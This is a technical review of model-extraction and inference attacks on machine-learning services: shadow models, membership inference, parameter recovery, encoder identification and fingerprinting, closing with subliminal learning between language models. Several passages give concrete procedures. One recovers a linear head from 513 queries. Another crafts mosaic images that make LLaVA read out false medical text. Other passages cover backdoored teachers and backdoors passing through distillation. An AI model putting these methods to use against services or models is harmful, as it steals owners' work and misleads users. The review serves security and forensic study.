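Ateniese, Felici and colleagues used shadow models before the method had that name. In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013; journal version 2015), they tried to learn about a classifier's secret training data. One classifier they attacked distinguished web traffic from DNS traffic, the lookups that turn website names into numerical addresses. To find out whether its training data had included visits to Google's search engine, they trained 70 similar classifiers, 35 with web traffic that all went to Google and 35 with web traffic that never did. They then trained a "meta-classifier" to tell the two groups apart.

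This was a white-box attack. The classifiers were support vector machines, which store the training examples closest to the border between two categories, and the meta-classifier took these stored examples as input. It correctly labelled about 96% of 5,291 stored examples as coming from a classifier trained with or without Google traffic. This is the accuracy on individual examples rather than whole classifiers, so it doesn't show how often the attack would be right about a new victim.

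The name "shadow model" comes from *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, a study of attacks on models that the attacker can only query. The researchers used Google's and Amazon's services to train classifiers on 10,000 shopping histories, and trained 20 shadow models on other shopping histories. They didn't know what kind of model either service built, but an attacker can get shadow models of the same kind by using the same service. The attack's median accuracy in identifying whether a record was in the training data was 94% for Google's model and 74% for Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all the datasets, the number of shadow models ranged from 10 for hospital records to 100 for small photographs.

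Shadow models need training data that resembles the victim's. An attacker who has none can start with a random record and keep changing it until the victim classifies it with high confidence. With records made this way, the attack on Google's model was still 90% accurate. But building shadow models this way requires a query to the victim for every change. The search may also fail for high-resolution images, which have too many possible changes to explore.

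Both studies use shadow models to get labelled examples of how models with a known property behave, as kennen does with its training networks. The attacker can't get these examples from the victim because they don't yet know the victim's property.

### The costs side by side

The table compares attacks from earlier sections. A GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day.

| Goal and attack | Shadow models trained | Queries to the victim | Queries to other services | Local computation | Reusable on the next victim |
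|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function stealing, three early attacks on image classifiers | 0 | 6,400 to 20 million | 0 | Training the surrogate | Any pictures collected, but not the victim's answers |
| Parameter recovery, logistic regression (Tramèr and colleagues) | 0 | 41 on average | 0 | Solving linear equations | No results |
| Parameter recovery, network with 100,480 parameters (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov) | 0 | 3 million | 0 | Under an hour | No results |
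| Attribute inference, kennen (Oh and colleagues) | 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 40 GPU-days | The metamodel, if the victim has the same categories |
| Attribute inference, *DREAM* | 7,000 for each style of picture | 100 | 0 | 45 GPU-days for 13,000 networks | The metamodel, if the victim has the same categories |
| Component identification, seven candidates (Chen and colleagues) | 35, optional | 700 | 0 | 350 searches of 30,000 steps each | All fingerprinting pairs |
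| Component identification, six encoders (Fu and colleagues) | 0 | 310 | 6 million, about $600 | Calculating changes to 300 pictures | All crafted pictures |

The figures for attribute inference include networks that an attacker wouldn't need. Oh and colleagues had 11,282 models after discarding weak networks and adding ensembles, but trained the metamodel on only 5,000. An attacker would therefore need less than half of the collection, which would take about 18 GPU-days to train.

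*DREAM* uses 7,000 networks per style, with 5,000 for training the metamodel, 1,000 for adjusting it and 1,000 as victims. The paper lists the amount of computing required as a limitation. But using more than 1,000 training networks per style brought no consistent gain, so 2,000 might be enough for two styles. Training those 2,000 would take about seven GPU-days.

The attack by Chen and colleagues uses 50 pairs for each of seven candidates, or 350 pairs and 700 queries in total. The attacker makes each pair with a separate search, and the searches take 10.5 million steps altogether. Each step passes a picture forward and backward through a candidate model, so the total is about the same as going through ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures eight times. A graphics processor that handled 500 pictures a second would finish in about six hours, much less than 18 GPU-days. Identification still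 takes some computation, though, even when the victim receives few queries.

Fu and colleagues move most of the expense to the services that offer the candidate encoders. With 50 pictures per candidate, 100 steps per picture and 200 queries per step, each candidate takes

$$50\times100\times200=1{,}000{,}000$$

queries, or about $100 at a typical price of $0.0001 per image. The victim receives only the ten original photographs and 50 crafted pictures for each of six candidates, 310 in all.

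The last column matters most to someone who wants to examine many services. If $F$ is the cost of preparation and $m$ the cost of attacking one victim, then $V$ victims cost

$$F+mV .$$

In identification and attribute inference, most of the work goes into $F$. An attacker who checks 100 services for the same seven components makes the 350 pairs once and sends 70,000 queries in total. In function stealing, the attacker can reuse little preparation across victims, because the attack needs each victim's own answers. At 60,000 queries per victim, as in *Knockoff Nets*, copying 100 services would take six million queries.

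### Which earlier attacks were expensive

Function stealing and parameter recovery usually need many queries but no shadow models, while kennen needs shadow models but few queries, so the two parts of the complaint apply to different attacks. Kennen sends the victim one-seventh as many queries as Chen and colleagues' attack does for seven candidates, although kennen receives probabilities and their attack receives only labels.

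Chen and colleagues joined the two drawbacks with "or", and most of the earlier attacks in the table do have one of them. But listing the two together can give the impression that an attacker usually faces both.

It also poorly describes the closest earlier attack. For seven candidates, the zero-feature method of Wang, Yao and colleagues takes 70 queries, a tenth as many as the later attack, and no shadow models except any used to choose the cut-off. Its weakness is that it requires probabilities and a student with only its last layer retrained. Chen and colleagues' main advance over this method was to weaken these assumptions, not to use fewer resources.

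### Longer lists of candidates

Identification takes more queries and searches as the number of candidates grows. At 50 pairs per candidate, $N$ candidates take $100N$ queries and $50N$ searches. With 64 candidates, the attacker needs 6,400 queries, the same number that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used to train their surrogate of MetaMind's digit classifier. With 1,000 candidates, the attacker needs 100,000 queries and 50,000 searches.

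The attacker can avoid some of these queries. If every candidate's pairs are built from the same 50 photographs, the victim needs to label those photographs only once, and the total for seven candidates falls from 700 queries to 400. The attacker could also start with a rough test, sending ten pairs for each of 100 candidates and then 40 more for each of the best ten. This would take 2,800 queries instead of 10,000. Chen and colleagues didn't test this approach, but ten pairs per candidate were enough for their attack to identify 120 of 126 students.

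A longer list of candidates also makes it more likely that an unrelated one will match by chance. If each of 100 unrelated candidates independently had a 1% chance of passing the threshold, at least one would pass about 63% of the time.

Shadow models can replace some of the queries. Shukla, Alam and colleagues needed fewer than 20 queries to distinguish 27 candidates, but they trained 270 shadow models to learn what answers to expect. An attacker who wants to send very few queries may therefore choose to train shadow models, which Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid.

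### Reference models and the answer "none"

Chen and colleagues themselves used shadow models to set the threshold for answering "none". They trained five practice students per candidate on clothing pictures, put a random three of the seven candidates on the list and attacked the students. They used students of listed teachers to measure how often a threshold allowed correct identifications, and the other students to measure how often it allowed false ones. After 20 rounds, they chose a threshold of 0.3.

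These 35 students are optional, because an attacker without them can use a threshold of $1.5/c$ for a victim with $c$ categories. For five categories or fewer, the students make no difference, since $1.5/c is already at least 0.3. For 100 categories, the formula gives 0.015, which is far too low because a candidate would pass with a single match in 50 pairs. Pairs made for VGG19 matched on 4% to 13% of attempts when the victim was one of three 100-category students of VGG16. If VGG16 had been missing from the candidate list, an attacker using the formula would have named a wrong model for all three.

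Shadow student models also take much less compute to train than kennen's networks. If the pretrained layers stay frozen, the attacker only has to train the small classifier on top. The attacker doesn't need shadow students to rank the candidate pretrained models, because the candidates' scores can be compared directly. But shadow students help the attacker decide whether even the best candidate is wrong, because they show how high an unrelated model can score.

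Model owners face the same problem when they look for stolen copies. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) presents a test for an owner who can see inside their own model but can only query the suspect. The owner looks for adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model misclassify them) that copies misclassify in the same way as the original but independently trained models don't.

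To find them, the owner trains 18 surrogates on the original model's answers and 18 reference models on the true labels. For an altered picture $x$, let $s$ be the share of surrogates that give the original model's wrong label, and $r$ the share of reference models that do. The picture's score, which Lukas and colleagues call conferrability, is

$$\text{confer}(x)=s\,(1-r).$$

They keep pictures that score at least 0.95. With 18 models of each kind, a picture passes only if all the surrogates make the mistake and none of the reference models do. A single exception in either group lowers the score to $17/18$, or 0.944.

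On CIFAR-10, the test separated retrained copies from independent models perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 1.0 (0.5 is chance). An earlier fingerprint, built from pictures near the original model's decision boundary, reached 0.63. However, the new test could miss a copy that started from a model pretrained on ImageNet if the copier also had pictures like those in CIFAR-10.

An owner can use the finished fingerprint on any number of suspects, but it works for only one original model. To protect a second model for the same task, the owner would have to train 18 new surrogates. The owner could probably reuse the reference models, because they learned from the true labels.

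Tests of language models often use reference models that somebody else has trained. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, for example, use public models as controls. Fu and colleagues use the other candidates as reference models, so they need no additional models. A test doesn't need reference models if it can rely on a known source of randomness, such as the order of the training data, which Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues use.

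### Counting bits

Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference in queries. If a victim can return $c$ different labels, then $n$ queries can produce at most $c^n$ different series of answers. To single out one of $M$ possibilities, an attacker needs at least $M$ different series:

$$c^n\ge M,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\log_2 M}{\log_2 c}.$$

The numerator is the number of bits the attacker has to learn, and the denominator is the most bits one label can carry, which is about 3.3 for a label from ten categories. The limit applies even if the attacker chooses each query after seeing the previous answers.

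| What the attacker wants to know | Number of possibilities | Bits | Minimum number of ten-category labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of seven candidates the victim contains, or none | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| The attributes of a network in kennen's collection, before ensembles | 18,144 | 14.1 | 5 |
| All the weights of ResNet18, at 32 bits each | $2^{374\text{ million}}$ | 374 million | 113 million |

The figure for ResNet18 is an upper limit, because different weights can give the same outputs. Accounting for reordered neurons lowers it only slightly, since a layer of 512 neurons has about $2^{3,900}$ possible orders, which takes about 3,900 bits off the total.

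Knowing how the victim's builders trained it could make a much larger difference. An attacker with the code and data of Oh and colleagues would need only about 24 bits to pick out one of the 18 million networks that their procedure could produce. The attacker could then retrain that network to get its weights, if training gave the same result every time. Prior knowledge helps with identification in a similar way, because public files already contain the candidates' weights and the attacker only has to learn which file the company used.

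Real attacks need many more queries than the minimum. Each fingerprinting pair either matches or doesn't, so it gives at most one bit for two queries. Chen and colleagues use 350 pairs to make a three-bit decision. A picture that got a different label for each candidate would be more efficient, but the attacker can't design one without knowing how the company's private classifier will label each candidate's features. One version of kennen does use such pictures, because the attacker can learn from its shadow models which label to expect from networks with each attribute.

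So the arithmetic doesn't explain why an attack needs shadow models. They contain no information about the particular victim, but the attacker uses them to learn how to interpret its answers. In parameter recovery, the attacker interprets the answers using the network's formula instead, and in identification, the attacker relies mostly on the candidates' public weights.

A serious objection to comparing 3 bits with 374 million is that a useful copy doesn't need the exact weights. In the attack on MetaMind's classifier, the 6,400 labels carried at most about 21,000 bits, but the surrogate trained on them still classified 81% of test digits correctly.

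An accurate copy may not need any information from the victim. Suppose the dog-and-cat service is right about 950 of 1,000 photographs. Someone who labels the photographs by eye and trains a model on them could match that accuracy without querying the service. Reproducing all the service's answers on those photographs would require more information, because the copier would have to know which 50 the service gets wrong. There are about $2^{282}$ ways to choose 50 photographs from 1,000, so this takes about 282 bits, which is far more than three but far fewer than 374 million.

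The objection is right about function stealing, and the size of the weight file is a poor guide to how hard it is to make a good copy. Actual attacks give a better comparison. On image services, Fu and colleagues used 310 queries for identification and 50,000 for copying, about 160 times as many. They chose 50,000 as a limit and didn't look for the minimum, and the true ratio depends on how good a copy the attacker wants.

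### Cheaper shadow models

Most work on reducing the compute needed for shadow models concerns membership inference, where the best attacks came to use more compute over time. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) says that leading methods such as LiRA and PMIA train hundreds of shadow models, compared with 10 to 100 in the original experiments. For each record they test, these methods estimate how models behave with and without that record in their training data.

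Some attackers can do without shadow models. A model usually makes smaller errors on records from its training data, so an attacker can guess that a record was in the data if the victim's error on it is below a threshold. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) found that this rule came "surprisingly close" to the accuracy of the original shadow-model attack. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes several later methods that also avoid shadow models. One trains a single small model to predict the range of scores the victim normally gives, and its developers reported results competitive with LiRA's at low false-positive rates. Other methods, used on language models, examine the least probable tokens in a text, because a text the model hasn't trained on is more likely to contain very improbable ones.

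Other researchers keep shadow models but try to get more from each. In 2018, *ML-Leaks* reduced the number to one and dropped the requirement that the attacker know the victim's structure. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* uses a mixture-of-experts design so that shadow models can share parts. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* trains its shadow models to mimic the victim, which makes them partly surrogates. According to the paper, ordinary distilled copies wouldn't be enough because they only reflect how the victim behaves on records outside its training data.

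Transfer learning can make the attacker's preparation easier too. *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a shadow student to infer whether a record was in the teacher's training data. The researchers point out that sites hosting public models often describe the training data, methods and settings, which helps an attacker build a realistic imitation. But the attack requires access to the student's internal features, so someone who can only query a service can't use it.

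It is less clear how much of this would help with attribute inference. The error threshold works because training has a predictable effect on errors, but no similar rule is known for telling one optimiser from another. Sharing parts between shadow models may also be harder, because kennen's have to differ in architecture for the metamodel to learn the differences, while those for membership inference can all have the victim's architecture.

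The most practical way so far to avoid training shadow models is to use public models instead, as Oh and colleagues did with ImageNet models and Li did with language models. However, an attacker can then only learn to recognise attributes that model builders have published. If builders don't disclose the batch size, for example, even a large collection of public models provides no labelled examples of it.

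## Cases where copying and identifying overlap

Someone who knows which public model a service contains can start a copy from that model's weights. Identification can therefore be the first stage of function stealing, and in one extreme case it is nearly all that the stealing requires.

### Stealing after identification

Chen and colleagues tried this on four victims that sort pictures into the ten categories of CIFAR-10. The victims used AlexNet, ResNet18, VGG16 and VGG19 as teachers and returned only labels. For each victim, they trained 12 surrogates by combining the four teachers with three classifier designs, and a thirteenth from scratch. The queries were pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection. With 10,000 or more queries, surrogates built on the victim's own teacher had higher accuracy and fidelity. Some did fairly well even with a different classifier, so the attacker doesn't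 have to guess the design of the victim's classifier.

Fu and colleagues measured the advantage on three services that contain Hugging Face's ResNet-50, which their attack had correctly identified in each. They sent each service 50,000 ImageNet images and trained three copies on the outputs. One copy used the right encoder, one used CLIP, and one was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

| Task | Copy built on | Accuracy, from probabilities | Fidelity, from probabilities | Fidelity, from labels |
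|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Right encoder | 91.48% | 98.16% | 92.80% |
| | Wrong encoder | 77.35% | 73.69% | 69.12% |
| | Nothing | 19.41% | 19.38% | 15.82% |
| House numbers | Right encoder | 55.80% | 62.02% | 28.48% |
| | Wrong encoder | 8.60% | 8.16% | 7.00% |
| | Nothing | 14.54% | 14.25% | 11.89% |
| 101 kinds of food | Right encoder | 62.61% | 76.35% | 54.71% |
| | Wrong encoder | 29.62% | 24.14% | 20.48% |
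| | Nothing | 2.40% | 2.49% | 3.65% |

An attacker would normally start from some public model, so comparisons with copies trained from scratch overstate the value of identification. Compared with starting from CLIP, which is a fairer test, using the right encoder still raises fidelity on CIFAR-10 by 24 points. Copies built on the right encoder also agree with the victim more often than they are correct, and the reverse is true of copies built on CLIP. The right encoder is therefore especially useful to an attacker who wants to reproduce the victim's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

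On house numbers, the copy built on CLIP did worse than the one trained from scratch, and worse than random guessing among ten digits. Identifying the wrong encoder could therefore leave an attacker with a worse copy than identifying none, although CLIP was the only wrong encoder tested.

Identification can help with other attacks. After finding the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA, Fu and colleagues used CLIP's public weights to make images that look like harmless mosaics but have nearly the same features as a picture of false medical text. Given these images, LLaVA read out the false text. The two examples in the paper show that the attack is possible, but not how often it works.

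### What inferred attributes add

Attribute inference also helps someone copy a model, but it provides a design to train rather than weights to start from. *DREAM* tested this with MAZE, a method for stealing models without real images, on a digit classifier with 86.43% accuracy. The copy reached 45.88% accuracy with a random architecture, 62.81% with the one *DREAM* inferred, and 68.46% with the true one. The inferred architecture gave three-quarters of the improvement that the true one gave over the random one, even though *DREAM* gets many individual attributes wrong.

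Kennen helped much less in making adversarial examples for ImageNet models. Pictures altered to fool several architecture families at once fooled the victim 82.2% of the time. Targeting the family that kennen predicted raised this to 85.7%, and knowing the true family would have raised it only to 86.2%. The attacker had little to gain because altered pictures often fool models of other families. With full access to the victim, the success rate was 100%.

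### When a name is enough for a full copy

Suppose an attacker has identified a frozen encoder with 512 features, and the company has added one linear layer that scores ten categories. Let $F(x)$ be the features of input $x$, and let $w_c$ and $b_c$ be the layer's weights and bias for category $c$. If the service returns exact probabilities $p_c$, then

$$\ln\frac{p_c(x)}{p_1(x)}=(w_c-w_1)\cdot F(x)+(b_c-b_1),\qquad c=2,\dots,10.$$

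The attacker reads the left side from the service's answer and computes $F(x)$ with the public encoder. The same equation solving works on logistic regression, but here features replace the raw inputs. Each query gives nine equations, each with its own 513 unknowns (512 weight differences and one bias difference), so 513 queries determine all 4,617 unknowns.

The queries are suitable if none of their feature lists, each with a 1 added for the bias, is a weighted sum of the others. The attacker can check this before sending any queries. The layer contains 5,130 numbers, 513 more than the attacker recovers, but the attacker doesn't need the other 513 because adding the same weights and bias to all ten categories leaves every probability unchanged.

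A smaller case has one feature and three categories, so two queries are enough. If the service returns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for a feature value of 0, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 for a value of 1, the log ratio of the second category to the first rises from −0.511 to 0, and that of the third to the first rises from −0.916 to 1.099. The attacker can then calculate, without another query, that the log ratios for a value of 2 must be 0.511 and 3.114, which gives probabilities of 0.04, 0.07 and 0.89.

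The same calculation can also check whether the attacker has identified the right encoder. With the wrong 512-feature encoder, the attacker can still fit all 513 answers, because there are as many unknowns as equations, but the solution will almost certainly mispredict the answer to a 514th query. In this idealised case, 514 ordinary pictures would be enough to test every 512-feature candidate and copy the service, without any fingerprinting pairs.

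Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, proved that the method works for any number of categories and tested it on text classifiers. One victim used BERT-small, a language encoder with 512 features, to classify sentences as positive or negative. After 513 queries, the copy agreed with it on every test sentence. On a task with three categories, perfect agreement took about two queries per feature. Rounding errors can make the smallest possible set of equations unstable, so the researchers recommend sending extra queries and finding the best fit.

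In practice, the assumption of exact probabilities is likely to fail first, because many services return only a label. The attacker then has no log ratios to solve for. Ito and colleagues point out that multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change any labels, so even unlimited labels can't determine the probabilities. An attacker can still train a close copy, as the 92.80% fidelity on CIFAR-10 shows, but loses the guarantee that 513 queries are enough.

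The assumption that the encoder is frozen also may not hold in practice. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-small along with the new layer, the copy's agreement with the victim fell to 79% on the two-category task and 44% on the three-category one, even with more queries. Companies have a strong reason to fine-tune the encoder, because doing so raised the first victim's own accuracy from 70% to 87%.

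The researchers partly made up for this with a hybrid attack. They trained a copy of the whole model, starting from the public encoder, then used the copy's features to solve for the last layer. With queries equal to a tenth of the victim's training data, the hybrid attack matched or beat ordinary training in accuracy for 17 of 18 combinations of model and task, though the gains were at most a few points.

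### When the private part is large

Knowing the encoder helps an attacker less if the company has added many weights of its own. *Gecko* (2026) describes a system in which customers run a public encoder themselves and send encrypted features to a private classifier. Attackers therefore know the encoder from the start, but the encoder produces about 104,000 features, so a linear layer for 101 categories has about 10.5 million weights.

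After 6,400 queries, a copy built on the exact frozen encoder reached only 55.81% accuracy, while a copy fully fine-tuned from the same pretrained network reached 85.71%. The equations above suggest a reason, since solving for the private layer would take 104,001 queries and 6,400 leave most of it undetermined. In another test, on CIFAR-10, copies built on the victim's own network had no consistent advantage over copies built on a different one.

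In the same study, a copy of an ordinary transfer-learning victim reached 93.11% accuracy, compared with the victim's 94.54%. The dog-and-cat service is much more like this victim than like *Gecko*, because the company reuses millions of weights and adds about a thousand.

### Hard cases

Five kinds of victim show where the goals separate. The table gives the result that would count as a success for each goal.

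| Victim | Function stealing | Parameter recovery | Attribute inference | Component identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled copy of another model | The copy's answers | The copy's weights, not its source's | The copy's own layers and training | The copy's base model, not its source |
| Heavily fine-tuned student | The student's answers | The weights after fine-tuning | The fine-tuning settings as well as the architecture | The original teacher |
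| Merged model | The merged model's answers | The combined weights | The architecture and merging method | The shared base or all the parents |
| Student of one of two teachers trained separately on the same data | The student's answers, including its mistakes | The student's weights | Much the same attributes for either teacher | The right one of the two teachers |
| Student of a backdoored teacher | Its ordinary answers and its response to the trigger | All weights, including those behind the backdoor | Its architecture and training | The backdoored teacher, not the clean one |

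DeepSeek distilled R1 into a Qwen model by training the Qwen model on R1's answers. The result contains Qwen's weights and some of R1's skill, but its pretrained component is Qwen. The neuron-matching test of Zhu and colleagues should link the model to Qwen but not to R1. The fingerprints of Lukas and colleagues can detect when an image classifier was trained on another's answers, even if the two share no weights. The two kinds of test can therefore disagree about a distilled model and both be right.

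**A heavily fine-tuned student.** Identification becomes less reliable as fine-tuning moves the weights, but a teacher that it wrongly reports as "none" may still be useful to a copier. In experiments by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, a copy that started from the public BERT-base and continued training on 6,734 queries agreed with a fine-tuned victim model on 93.3% of sentences.

**A merged model.** Developers can combine several fine-tuned versions of one base by averaging their weights. Suppose fine-tuning moved two versions away from the base by the changes $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, which have the same length $d$ and are at right angles. Then the merged model's distances from the base and from the first version are

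$$\left\lVert\frac{\Delta_1+\Delta_2}{2}\right\rVert=\left\lVert\frac{\Delta_2-\Delta_1}{2}\right\rVert=\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\approx0.71\,d .$$

The distance from the second version is the same, so distance alone doesn't distinguish any of the three. For such a model, a test that returns a set of related models makes more sense than one that must return a single name.

There is little evidence on how well tests handle merged models. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls it crucial to check whether a fingerprint remains detectable after merging. *EverTracer* (2025) tested merging with a different kind of fingerprint, texts that the owner has made the model memorise, but describes its range of test cases as limited.

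Identification methods can distinguish between models trained separately on the same data. Chen and colleagues correctly identified which of their two AlexNets each of the 36 student models was built on. Fu and colleagues had Hugging Face and Microsoft versions of both ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. They identified the right version for 11 of 12 services and answered "none" for the twelfth.

The right encoder doesn't always score far above the others. For one service built on Microsoft's ResNet-50, the right encoder matched on 46% of the crafted pictures, and Hugging Face's ResNet-50 came second with 22%. For a service built on Hugging Face's version, the right encoder matched on 16% and Microsoft's on 8%. If the right encoder had been missing from the list, the other ResNet-50 would have scored highest in both cases.

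**A clean teacher and its backdoored version.** A backdoor makes a model misbehave when an input contains a hidden trigger. Chen and colleagues made backdoored versions of three teachers by fine-tuning the clean ones, then built 27 students on clean teachers and 27 on backdoored ones. Choosing from six candidates, the attack identified the right teacher for 15 of the students built on clean teachers and 19 of those built on backdoored ones.

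The attack correctly identified the teachers of 34 of the 54 students, whereas guessing among the six candidates would get nine right on average. The hard part is separating the two versions of each teacher. A method that always found the right pair and then guessed between its two versions would get 27 right on average. If most of the attack's errors were between the two versions, it did only somewhat better than that. A security team could use such a result to decide which services to examine, but not to conclude that a service is safe.

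Function stealing can miss the backdoor too, because a surrogate without it can still have perfect fidelity on test pictures that don't contain the trigger.

### When distillation needs a shared base

Copying a skill doesn't require a shared base. DeepSeek showed this by using R1's answers to train Qwen. Subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through data that doesn't mention it, seemed different because the preference for owls that Cloud and colleagues studied generally passed only between models with the same base.

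Their theoretical explanation relies on shared starting weights, and a simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose the source model's weights differ from the copy's by a small change $\Delta$. For any input, the outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the copy's weights by $\eta J^{T}J\Delta$, and

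$$\Delta\cdot\eta J^{T}J\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge0 .$$

So the step never moves the copy away from the source along the direction that separates them, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. If the two models started from unrelated weights, $\Delta$ is large and the approximation fails.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the trait inside the models. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the source's internal values in a consistent direction, and they found that training the copy on the source's number sequences shifts the copy's values in nearly the same direction. When they removed the shift from the source as it wrote the numbers, the trait barely transferred. The shift found in OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen. They concluded that different models represent concepts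 differently, which would explain why the trait doesn't pass between them.

Subliminal learning varies even within a single model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when a prompt gave the source model its preference.

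Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) that a shared base isn't strictly necessary. They trained many copies on number sequences from models with a favourite animal, and compared them with control copies trained on sequences from models without one. The table shows how many copies were more likely than every control to name the animal, and the median increase among those copies.

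| Source and copy | Copies above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training texts | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

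Transfer between different models occurs but is usually much weaker. Part of the signal is how often the source writes each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, Pythia copies kept 40% to 92% of the effect, while OLMo copies kept 5% to 36%. Blank and colleagues had earlier concluded that the effect requires an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, but Tang and colleagues produced it without one.

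The shared base matters much less if the copy learns from the source's probabilities instead of its finished text. In another experiment, the copy wrote ordinary text and the source supplied its probabilities for every next token. The preference passed to the copy in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs with the same base had no consistent advantage. Most of these models were small and the traits were simple preferences, so the effect could be much stronger or weaker in large commercial models.

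Providers of closed models mostly return text, so the base still matters to anyone copying one. A copy built on the same base as its source could inherit the source's preferences, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that backdoors can transfer this way too. A security team that knows a copy's source therefore also needs to know the copy's base.

### The same test in an owner's hands

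Chen and colleagues suggest that an independent forensic service could run the identification test for owners who want to trace their models. They also suggest that the test could complement watermarks, which an owner has to put into a model before releasing it. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a copyright auditor does the identification. If the suspect model is a closed service, the auditor has to rely on queries, as an attacker does.

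Papers differ in what they count as a match. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) treats a suspect as positive if someone made it from the owner's model by further training or by storing its weights at lower precision. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also includes models distilled from the owner's without permission. Flagging such a distilled model when it was built on an unrelated base would be a false alarm under the first definition and a correct detection under the second. An owner making an accusation has to say whether the suspect reused the model's weights or copied its answers.

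Even a correct match doesn't show wrongdoing. Cursor used Kimi through a commercial partnership, and the fingerprint would be the same without one. Yoon and colleagues went beyond identification by describing Pangu's alleged descent from Qwen as potential copyright infringement. Whether it infringes also depends on the licence and on facts that Huawei disputes.

Before accusing anyone, an owner could check their suspicion by doing what a thief would do next. They would train a classifier on the suspected encoder, using the service's answers, and see whether it agrees with the service much better than classifiers built on other encoders do. The difference was large in the CIFAR-10 test by Fu and colleagues, but measuring it took 50,000 queries. The check would also require the owner to copy a service that might have nothing to do with their model.
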